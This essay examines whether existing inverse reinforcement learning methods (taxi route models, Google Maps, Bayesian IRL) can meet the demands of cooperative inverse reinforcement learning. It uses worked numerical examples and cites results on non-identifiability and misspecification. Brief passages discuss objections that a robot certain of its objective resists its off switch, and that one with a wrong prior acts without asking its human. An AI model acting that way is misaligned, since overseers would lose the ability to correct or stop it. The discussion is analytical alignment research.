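# Can existing machine-learning methods learn human preferences in the way cooperative inverse reinforcement learning requires?

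## What Russell said, and what CIRL asks of a learner

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, and the human's preferences determine its size. Only the human knows those preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what she does while also being useful to her.

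In their household example, a woman makes coffee in her kitchen every morning while a robot watches. The robot should learn that she likes coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself. If she makes her cup as fast as she can, the robot learns little. So she might slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup and get it wrong. Nobody has to write down a complete list of what she wants from breakfast.

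Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, later made the game the technical centre of *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers in which he calls it an assistance game. His case for it starts with a criticism of how engineers build AI systems now. They give a machine an objective, and the machine optimises it whether or not the objective is right. A machine that treats its objective as certain has no reason to respond when people tell it to stop.

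Instead, he offers three principles, meant as a guide for engineers and not as laws for the machine to follow. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, it starts out unsure what they are, and whatever it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. "Preferences" is very broad here: if a person could watch films of two lives she might lead, her preferences would determine which life she chose. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains that he takes this indirect approach because people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs.

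CIRL therefore depends heavily on the robot's ability to learn preferences from behaviour. If no method can do this, CIRL is still sound game theory, but nobody can build the robot it describes.

### The game

A CIRL game has the following parts, with the kitchen as a gloss:

- S, the states of the world: whether the pot is full, whether the hotplate is on.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. She can brew, point or explain; it can brew, ask or wait.
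- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, θ, is the true one: how much she cares about strong coffee, about speed, about waste.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function, which gives a number to each combination of state and actions, higher for what a person with parameters θ prefers.
- P₀, a starting probability for each combination of state and θ.
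- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action, and then the game moves to the next state. Both receive the same reward, but the robot cannot use it to infer θ, because by definition its strategy depends only on past states and actions. The value of θ stays fixed for the whole game, so the model does not cover someone whose preferences change partway through, such as a woman who goes off coffee.

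The starting probabilities over θ are the robot's prior, meaning how likely it takes each set of preferences to be before she has done anything. After watching her it has a posterior, which is the same probabilities corrected by the evidence. Bayes' rule does the correcting:

P(θ | what she did) ∝ P(θ) × P(what she did | θ)

The robot's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider. After observing the human's behaviour, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's previous weight by how well that hypothesis predicted the behaviour, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A reward function outside the space gets no weight, whatever she does.

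The last factor in the formula needs a theory of how a person with preferences θ would behave, or a human model. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are chosen more often without being chosen always:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The parameter β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and her behaviour carries no information about θ. As β grows, she nearly always takes the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that assumes a perfectly reliable person can't distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same best action. If someone buys at 50 cents every time, she might value the thing at 51 cents or at five dollars. Her choices reveal more if she wavers a little, because how often she buys then depends on how much she values it.

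Because θ is hidden, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters and must act on its beliefs about the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the robot, reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. They also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering the history, so a learner's main task is to compute that posterior.

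The paper acknowledges two problems with this reduction. POMDPs are hard to solve, so algorithms for the game have worked only in small environments. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot follow a plan someone has worked out for both of them in advance, which real people will not do.

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as though the robot were not there. CIRL drops that assumption. The person gains when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it, and the robot has a reason to ask her questions.

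### What Russell said

Russell describes IRL as already an important tool, and he did not claim that machines were unable to learn preferences. His main example is Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters, in which an algorithm inferred what expert pilots were trying to do from their imperfect flying and then flew the stunts better than they had. The remark about missing examples comes ten pages later and is about a narrower point.

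Russell considers what happens as a robot, Robbie, gets more and more evidence about the preferences of one person, Harriet. If Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to Harriet's real preferences, he becomes both more certain and more accurate. If the prior rules them out, he still becomes more certain. In Russell's example, Robbie starts out sure that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and that a paperclip and a staple together are always worth a dollar to her. Her true value for a paperclip is 12 cents, but Robbie ends up certain that it is 25.

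An endnote explains the mechanism. Robbie offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. Her refusal is sensible, because at her true value she would be swapping 88 cents for 48. But she should have accepted under every hypothesis Robbie has, so he must treat the refusal as a mistake. If she valued a paperclip at 25 cents, the mistake would cost her 25 cents; if she valued it at 30, it would cost her 50. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones, so with each refusal the probability concentrates further near 25 cents, the lowest value he can consider.

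Widening the range fixes that case, but not one where Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, because no single number describes her preferences. Russell then supposes that Harriet cares about the climate and that Robbie has a long list of things she might have in mind, such as sea level and rainfall, but the list omits the colour of the sky. Robbie will turn the sky orange if that lets him do slightly better on the rest. Russell's remedy is to leave room in the prior for an unbounded number of unlisted attributes. When Harriet's decisions make no sense in terms of the attributes Robbie knows about, he should infer that some other attribute is at work and try to find out what it is.

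The statement is about robots with this last ability. On page 202 Russell writes that there are, "as far as I know, no working examples of Robbies of this kind", and adds that "the general idea is encompassed within current thinking about machine learning".

Many people will have seen the remark second-hand. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives it as "no working example", applies it to the weekday-and-weekend case, and calls the pair of claims "half-meaningless and half-reassuring". The wording differs slightly from the book's, but the review and the book both place the gap in the choice of hypotheses, not in preference learning as a whole.

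An endnote gives the half-meaningless part some content. Russell cites a 1995 paper by Avrim Blum, Lisa Hellerstein and Nick Littlestone on learning with finitely or infinitely many irrelevant attributes, and a 2013 paper by Lori Dalton on Bayesian feature selection, as the kind of mathematics that may be needed. This is existing machine-learning work on picking out the few attributes that matter from a great many that don't. It is less clear whether it can handle the orange sky, because feature selection normally starts from attributes that somebody has already measured, and nobody gave Robbie sky colour as an attribute.

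### The paperclip case in numbers

Scott Alexander raises the opposite worry on Slate Star Codex. A robot must consider day-dependent values to be able to learn them, but one that considered every possibility would learn only what Harriet thinks of paperclips at 12:08 AM on January 14th in her bedroom. Neither Russell nor Alexander works this through, though it takes only a few lines. The figures that follow are illustrative, not experimental.

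A shop sells paperclips at 50 cents. Harriet values one at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.1 (values in cents), which for a choice between buying and not buying becomes

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (value − price)))

A person who values a paperclip at 80 cents buys it about 95% of the time, and one who values it at 12 cents buys it about 2% of the time. In one week, Harriet buys on both weekend days and refuses on all five weekdays.

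| Hypothesis | Chance of buying on a weekend day | Chance of refusing on a weekday | Chance of the whole week | Posterior if the day-dependent hypothesis starts at 0 | Posterior if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80 | 95% | 5% | 0.0000002 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Always 12 | 2% | 98% | 0.0004 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 80 at weekends, 12 on weekdays | 95% | 98% | 0.81 | 0 | 97% |

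The robot that considers only "always 80" and "always 12" starts by giving them equal weight. Five refusals outweigh two purchases, so the odds favor "always 12" by nearly 2,000 to one. The robot is now more than 99.9% sure of an answer that is wrong every weekend. It treats each Saturday purchase as a slip, and more data makes the error worse, because a second week like the first multiplies the odds by nearly 2,000 again.

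The problem doesn't show up in the posterior, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Even the most probable hypothesis gave what happened that week a chance of only about 1 in 2,300, which is a sign that all of them fit badly. The robot will miss this unless it checks the fit separately, as some later robots do.

If the day-dependent hypothesis starts with a probability of 1% and the other two split the rest, it reaches about 97% after the same week. If it starts at zero, it stays there, since zero times anything is zero. The robot needed to give the right answer some probability at the start, but it could be small.

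Suppose the robot's list includes every possible pattern, so that the value Harriet puts on a paperclip at any moment is either 80 or 12 cents, independent of its value at every other moment. When she buys on Saturday, the robot becomes 98% sure that she valued paperclips at 80 cents that day, but it is still at fifty-fifty for the following Saturday. After watching her for forty years, it would be no better at predicting what she will value tomorrow. The robot is useless even though it follows Russell's advice exactly, since it always gives the true pattern a probability above zero.

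The lack of connection between moments is a bigger problem than the number of hypotheses. If the seven days of the week can have any mixture of 80s and 12s, repeated weekly, there are 126 possible patterns besides the two constant ones. Spreading the 1% evenly over all 126 gives the right one a starting probability of less than one in ten thousand. Its probability rises to about 22% after one week and about 99% after a second week like the first. The robot needed only one extra week with this much wider space, because what it learned on one Saturday still applied to the next.

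So a usable prior has to be broad and also has to specify which regularities to expect, and somebody or something has to supply those expectations. A person can do this by hand for paperclips and weekdays, but not for everything a human being might care about.

### Five requirements

The CIRL game and the paperclip example together show five things that a learning method must do to play the robot's part. A method can do some of them without doing the rest.

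*Inference from imperfect behaviour.* Russell warns that people's failings affect the choices a machine observes. He imagines a corrupt official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that learns properly from this man infers that he badly wants his children to be educated and looks for other ways to help, rather than learning to take bribes. We can test a method by giving it behaviour that contains mistakes, then checking whether the reward function it infers ranks the options in a new situation as the person would. A method fails this test if it merely reproduces the person's actions, mistakes included.

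The learner has to preserve its uncertainty by outputting a probability distribution over reward functions. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, several early IRL algorithms computed a set of reward functions that fitted the behaviour, then used a rule of thumb to select one. That may be fine for flying a helicopter, but in an assistance game it discards information the robot needs to decide when to ask. The test is whether the method's stated confidence matches its accuracy. About nine in ten of the preferences to which it assigns 90% probability should turn out to be right.

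Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objects that keeping the robot uncertain about human preferences protects people only temporarily. Once the robot has nothing left to learn, it optimises the average of its remaining hypotheses and behaves like the fixed-objective machines Russell wanted to replace, including in how it treats its off switch. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book and this objection for the Alignment Newsletter, answers that this does harm only if the robot's beliefs are wrong by then. A robot that has correctly learned everything will have learned that people don't like being killed. Shah's answer seems right, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the robot's prior and its model of humans.

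*An adequate hypothesis space.* Russell's remark was about this requirement, and the paperclip example shows that the test needs two parts. The method must give the person's real preferences, or something close enough to act on, a probability above zero, and after seeing some behaviour it must predict new cases better than it did at the start. The robot with two constant values fails the first part, and the robot with unrelated moments fails the second. A method may also pass if it starts with a modest hypothesis space, detects that nothing in it fits, and adds to it. Rohin Shah describes a version of this as Russell's answer to the problem. The prior starts with simple hypotheses and adds more complicated ones as the simple ones fail, in the limit perhaps including every hypothesis a computer could express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but he also thinks that the computation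 may be infeasible and that it isn't clear how such a prior would handle people whose preferences change.

*A sound human model.* If Harriet works across town and does not pass the shop on weekdays, her five "refusals" in the week of paperclips are no evidence, and the two remaining purchases favour "always 80" by about 1,900 to one. The robot is again more than 99.9% sure, but of the opposite answer. It has the same seven days of behaviour and the same two hypotheses, and differs only in what it assumes about how her preferences lead to her behaviour.

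Real cases are messier than this one, partly because people never consider most of their options. Shah gives the example that he wasn't considering becoming a fireman while he wrote his newsletter, so his continuing to write is weak evidence of how he feels about firefighting. The robot's presence can also change how a person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some CIRL games a person does better by departing from expert behaviour, since a somewhat worse action now can teach the robot more. A robot that takes this teaching for ordinary expert behaviour will misinterpret it. A human model therefore passes only if it describes the behaviour of real people well, including people who know that a machine is learning from them, and if moderate errors in it produce only moderate errors in the inferred reward. Shah thinks a fully correct model "sounds extremely hard". He allows that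 people might correct mistakes as they arise, since an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off, but he isn't convinced that this is enough.

CIRL requires a robot to act well while it is still unsure what the human wants. Even with a good posterior over reward functions, the robot needs a way to choose its actions. Shah makes this point about *Inverse Reward Design*, another paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that paper, a robot trained on dirt, grass and gold encounters lava for the first time. It correctly infers that its reward function carries no information about lava, and it avoids the lava because its designers also made it risk-averse. But the same risk aversion would make it avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen gold before.

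Russell's hotel example shows what better behaviour looks like. Robbie could book Harriet a hotel, and he thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If he explains the plan and waits, there is a 40% chance that she vetoes it, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she approves it, in which case its average value is +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18, so Robbie should ask. If interrupting her would reduce that value by more than 8, he should book without asking. If her answers were close to random, he should give them less weight, as in Russell's example of a self-driving car carrying a naughty two-year-old. A method passes if the robot asks, waits or acts according to what it still doesn't know, and if the person ends up better off than with a robot that follows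 its best guess.

The hotel example also shows how a failure on one requirement can lead to a failure on another. Suppose Robbie's prior runs from 0 to +60 because whoever built it never imagined that Harriet might hate the hotel. He now expects booking at once to be worth +30, and waiting for her answer to be worth the same, since he is certain she would say yes. If asking has any downside, however small, he books without asking, even if the true value is −40, and his calculation is correct given his prior. Ryan Carey raised this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, arguing that an off switch should not depend on the robot having the right beliefs about what people want, because the switch is there for when everything else has gone wrong.

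## Inferring rewards from demonstrations: drivers and their routes

Route choice suits inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) unusually well because drivers leave precise records of where they went, and a map shows the roads they could have taken instead. Much of what they care about on the way, such as time, tolls and awkward turns, is already on the map or easy to add. If IRL can't learn preferences here, it is unlikely to learn them in harder settings, such as home kitchens.

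The learner has to work out how drivers trade these things off. The fastest way to the airport might involve four left turns across traffic, and a driver who avoids it shows something about how much she dislikes those turns, even though she might not be able to quantify it herself.

### Fitting weights to routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by a list of feature counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a route is the sum of its counts multiplied by their weights. The weights are the reward parameters θ, and the hypothesis space contains every possible setting of them. The method then assumes that

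P(route | θ) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

Here f(route) is the list of counts, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes between the same two places, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole routes, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The name "maximum entropy" is used because, of the many probability distributions over routes that would reproduce the drivers' average feature counts, this one adds no preference between routes beyond what those counts require.

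Fitting the weights is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how likely each route would be if drivers had those weights.
3. Use these probabilities to find the average feature counts that such drivers would produce.
4. Subtract them from the averages in the real trips, and move each weight in the direction of the difference.
5. Repeat until the differences disappear.

With f̃ for the real averages, step 4 is

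change in θ ∝ f̃ − Σ P(route | θ) × f(route)

In an invented example, drivers can take two routes across town. The short route takes 10 minutes and has three left turns, and the long route takes 12 minutes and has none. Drivers take the short route on three trips out of ten. A first guess of −0.5 per minute and 0 per left turn gives the short route a probability of 73%, or an average of 2.2 left turns per trip. The drivers actually average 0.9, so the loop lowers the left-turn weight. Their trips are also slower than the guess implies, so it moves the weight on minutes towards zero. The loop stops at about −0.22 per minute and −0.43 per left turn, where the short route has a probability of 30%. These drivers seem to dislike a left turn about as much as two extra minutes of driving.

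But weights of −0.5 and −0.62 also give 30%, and they make a left turn only as bad as 1.2 extra minutes of driving. Weights of 0 and −0.28 give 30% too, and they describe drivers who don't care about time. This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, because other trips can resolve it. If drivers elsewhere choose between two routes with the same turns, and 88% of them take the one that is four minutes faster, the weight on minutes must be close to −0.5.

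The number of routes on a real map grows exponentially with their length, so there are too many to list. The algorithm instead works backwards from the destination. For each junction, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of every route from there to the destination, and these sums give the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver would use each road, which is all that step 3 needs.

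If the drivers' real reward is a weighted sum of the same features, then once the counts match, the learner's routes are on average exactly as good for the drivers as their own, even if the learner has the wrong weights. This guarantee is useful for a machine that imitates drivers, but less useful for one that should do better than they do.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces over 12 weeks covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The features were 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The researchers split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. To save computing time, they compared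 each trip only with reasonably good alternatives.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights under which the driver's route scores clearly higher than every other route. It does badly when no such weights exist, which is common when drivers make mistakes.

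The methods in the two bottom rows use almost the same idea but model human choice differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of a third. If she chooses turn by turn, the route that branches off alone gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The turn-by-turn model gives a route a lower probability only because it passes more junctions. The results differ by about two percentage points, all of it due to the assumption about how people choose.

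Taxi drivers are also an unusual sample. They know the city well, and their routes partly reflect what pleases passengers and earns fares, so the fitted weights reflect the demands of the job as well as the drivers' own preferences. The model also uses one set of weights for all 25 drivers.

The same model can infer where a driver is going. Given part of a trip, Bayes' rule favours destinations that the route so far would be a sensible way to reach, so a driver heading west is probably not going to the east side. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same group, tests predictions of the next turn, the whole route and the destination. The model represents uncertainty about the driver's destination in the way CIRL requires, but it uses a single estimate of her preferences.

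### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes and colleagues at Google applied IRL to the world's roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their road network had about 200 million states, and they used 110 million trips for training and another 10 million for validation. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years. As far as they knew, their study was the largest published one of IRL in a real-world setting.

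The researchers made the problem manageable by splitting the world into regions with a separate model for each, and by merging road segments that offer no choice of turn. They also changed the human model to one in which a driver weighs up all the possible routes for the next few steps and follows the best one after that. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may really plan this way, but the evidence is thin, because the gain in accuracy over the next-best IRL method was only about 0.4% for driving.

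The strong baseline added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. For driving worldwide, its suggestion exactly matched the route people took on 42.8% of trips. The IRL system matched on 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the improvement was 24.1%, but that comparison covers only nine test cities because worldwide data did not exist.

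An exact match is a strict test because the average drive had about 100 road segments and two people making the same trip may want different routes. Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so some drivers were presumably following its suggestions. That should have helped the old system, which makes the improvement more convincing, but it also makes the trips weaker evidence of what people would choose on their own.

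Much of the improvement came from a change to the reward function. In the nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of drives. The new algorithm matched 45.5% when the reward function was a weighted sum of features and 46.3% when it was a neural network. When the researchers also gave every stretch of road its own adjustable reward, the match rate rose to 50.3%.

One of these adjustments was for a road in Nottingham that the map data marked as private property because it had a gate. Google Maps therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, but drivers used the road anyway because the gate is almost never closed. Using the extra parameters, the system learned a large positive reward for that stretch and began to recommend it.

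This result helps anyone driving through Nottingham, but the drivers have no special liking for that stretch of road. The map was wrong, and the learning algorithm could only fix it by changing the reward. If the gate were locked next week, the system would keep routing people to it until new data arrived. The learned reward also wouldn't help with any other gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful data cleaning, their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

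Barnes (2023), in a blog post on the project, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, mentions "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments but gives no figures from them. The measurements show that the system predicts routes better, which is slightly different from showing that drivers were happier with their journeys.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Google's system produces one reward for each road. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead assigns a probability to every reward function. It gives the example of an agent that keeps returning to one place. This behaviour is consistent with the agent valuing that place or either of two others it can reach from there.

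Their learner starts with a prior over rewards, assumes Boltzmann-rational choices at each step, and updates by Bayes' rule. The prior can include expectations about what rewards are usually like. For an adventure game in which a player collects treasure and avoids guards, they built a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, the reward for picking up the treasure doesn't depend on whether a door is locked. The paperclip robot needed this kind of expectation to connect one Saturday with the next.

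The posterior is hard to compute. To judge how well a reward function explains a left turn, the learner has to work out how good the turn was under that function, which depends on the best route from there onwards. So it has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. Maximum-entropy IRL also plans repeatedly, but only for the weights it tries while searching for the best fit, whereas a Bayesian learner has to explore all the reward functions that fit reasonably well.

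Ramachandran and Amir do this with a sampling algorithm called PolicyWalk. It makes a small change to the current reward function, checks whether the best plan is still the best, and repairs the plan if it isn't. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how well the new function fits the prior and the evidence. Over a long run, the share of time it spends on each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability.

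They proved that, with a uniform prior over a suitably small range of rewards, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which counts as efficient in theory. For a network the size of Pittsburgh's, with a separate reward on each of 300,000 segments, that square is 90 billion. Using 22 feature weights instead would make the search much smaller, but every step would still require computing a plan for the whole network.

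Their experiments were much smaller, with simulated agents in randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier IRL algorithm. In a problem with 16 states, the posterior was close to the true spread of reward functions that could have produced the behaviour. This is encouraging because cooperative IRL requires the learner to preserve uncertainty, but the simulated agents behaved roughly as the learner assumed.

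Barnes and colleagues included Bayesian IRL in their comparisons, but their version kept only Ramachandran and Amir's human model and returned the single most probable reward function instead of a distribution. Sampling has improved since PolicyWalk. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that needs much less computation per step, scales better and also handles continuous spaces. Still, the problems for which researchers have computed a full posterior are far smaller than a map of the world.

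### Taste or ignorance

Another problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that a driver's choice of route depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences. Suppose Harriet can drive home by the coast road in 25 minutes or by the motorway in 15, and she usually takes the coast road. She may like the sea, or she may only want to get home quickly and wrongly believe that the motorway takes 29 minutes.

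Suppose β is 0.5 per minute and the sea view is worth 14 minutes to the Harriet who likes it. For her, the coast road is better by the equivalent of 4 minutes. The mistaken Harriet wrongly believes it is better by 4 minutes. A third possibility is that Harriet hates the view, wants the journey to last as long as possible, and tends to choose whatever she likes least. This sounds silly but fits equally well.

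| What Harriet wants | How she chooses | Chance of taking the coast road | Road a driverless car should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view, and to get home soon | Knows both journey times | 88% | Coast |
| Only to get home soon | Thinks the motorway takes 29 minutes | 88% | Motorway |
| No view, and to get home late | Tends to pick the worse option | 88% | Motorway |

Every trip she makes is equally likely under all three explanations, so a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probabilities for them will still have equal probabilities after ten years of her commuting. A standard IRL algorithm does worse. It assumes that she knows the journey times, and so it becomes confident that she loves the sea.

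*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is true in general. It splits a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is simple, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

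The paper assumes that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person more can't help. This makes the problem worse than the one with left turns and minutes, which watching other trips could settle. If the learner makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

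The paper's main argument is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, fails too. It measures the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program containing Harriet's true reward function and planner also determines her behaviour. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into an explanation in which she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. This is about as short as an explanation can be, and it makes her perfectly rational, but it is useless to an assistant because it implies that she wanted all of her mistakes.

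The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They only conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and "shortest program" depends on the programming language, so the argument is not conclusive. The third Harriet doesn't depend on the conjecture, because turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. Simplicity is therefore hardly any help in distinguishing a person who wants something from a person who wants the reverse and always fails to get it.

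Yet people work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to err, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be enough for machines too.

The coast road example gives some support to that hope. Suppose we tell Harriet that the motorway takes 15 minutes. On her next trip, she still takes the coast road with a probability of 88% if she likes the view, but only 0.7% if she had been mistaken about the motorway. Another drive along the coast would therefore be evidence, by about 130 to one, that she likes the view rather than that she was mistaken.

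This works only if she believed what she was told. A Harriet who wants to get home quickly but ignores all traffic information would carry on as before. So the theorem still holds, but choosing between the explanations of her behaviour takes only a very weak assumption, that people usually believe an accurate journey time. That seems easy to accept for one road, but finding enough equally plausible assumptions to cover everything people get wrong is much harder, and researchers have mostly done it one bias at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

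### A slightly wrong human model

If every usable human model is an approximation, it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this mathematically for the three most common models, assuming the learner has unlimited data but the wrong model. They use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The stricter one requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

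A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error, even by the weaker standard. By that same standard, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of its own randomness parameter.

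The Boltzmann condition allows random mistakes, so a driver can miss her turning one day in five without invalidating the inference. But the mistaken Harriet does not meet the condition, because she usually takes the worse road.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate (the γ of the CIRL game) or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate found the discount-rate result surprising, since researchers tend to choose the rate rather arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that both results should apply to most human models.

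These standards are demanding, though, because they require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same ranking. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies. But their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measured the size of the errors and concluded that a very mild error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

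IRL works well in Google Maps despite this fragility, partly because a system can predict routes correctly with the wrong reward function. A system that wrongly infers that Harriet loves the sea will still predict her drive home, and its mistake matters only when it starts making decisions for her. Route planners also make strong assumptions that happen to be reasonable for roads. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, assume that a driver dislikes left turns equally wherever she is going, which lets them apply weights learned on one trip to another. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results can fail to hold when the learner can rule out most reward functions in advance. For example, if only a single step can ever carry a reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm. Simplifying assumptions of this kind are more often reasonable for roads than for most of human life.

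### Route learning and the five requirements

IRL meets the first requirement when drivers' mistakes are random. It can learn rewards from their routes, and those rewards also apply to trips outside the training data. It can't identify a mistake that people make consistently unless the human model already includes that mistake.

Bayesian IRL preserves uncertainty on small problems, though only over the reward functions and human models that the researcher included.

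The hypothesis space is adequate for ordinary driving because people chose the features with driving in mind. Google's method has a separate reward for each stretch of road, so it could capture drivers' preference for a sea view, even if nobody had listed that as a feature, by giving that road a bonus. But nothing would link the bonus to the sea, so the method would have to learn the preference again from scratch in another seaside town.

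The human model is the weakest part. Its assumptions are good enough to predict routes, but the theory gives little reason to trust them for inferring what drivers would want if they were better informed.

The method mostly doesn't cover how to act under uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that must choose a policy from the evidence it already has should optimise the average of the reward functions that remain possible. Suppose a driverless car gives equal probability to Harriet liking the view and to her thinking the motorway is slow. The coast road is better by the equivalent of 4 minutes in the first case and worse by 10 in the second, so the car should take the motorway, which is better by 3 on average. As with Robbie and the hotel, asking her first would be better still, by an average of 2 minutes' worth per trip, but neither the taxi model nor the Google system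 can ask.

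## CIRL games solved in small worlds

A taxi driver in Pittsburgh has no reason to help an algorithm that learns from her routes, and the algorithm does nothing for her while it learns. In CIRL, the human has a reason to make her preferences clear, and the robot can start helping while it is still learning them. Researchers have computed good strategies for these games, mostly in grids and toy kitchens, and have occasionally tried them with real people.

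### Two players, one planner

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. In CIRL the only private information is θ, the human's preferences, so the game can be reduced to a POMDP with one decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by imagining a coordinator that sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists what to do under each possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and does what the rule says. The coordinator sees her action, updates its beliefs about θ, and issues the next pair of instructions.

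The difficulty is the number of decision rules. At each step, the coordinator chooses among

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

combinations, where the bars mean "the number of". Suppose a human and a robot are cooking with three ingredients, and on each turn each of them can prepare one ingredient or do nothing. That gives each of them four actions. If she might want either of two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. With six recipes there are 16,384, and with twenty there are over four trillion, all for a single turn. Russell wants the robot to consider a wide range of preferences, and here the number of possible preferences is in the exponent.

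### Why a teacher should differ from an expert

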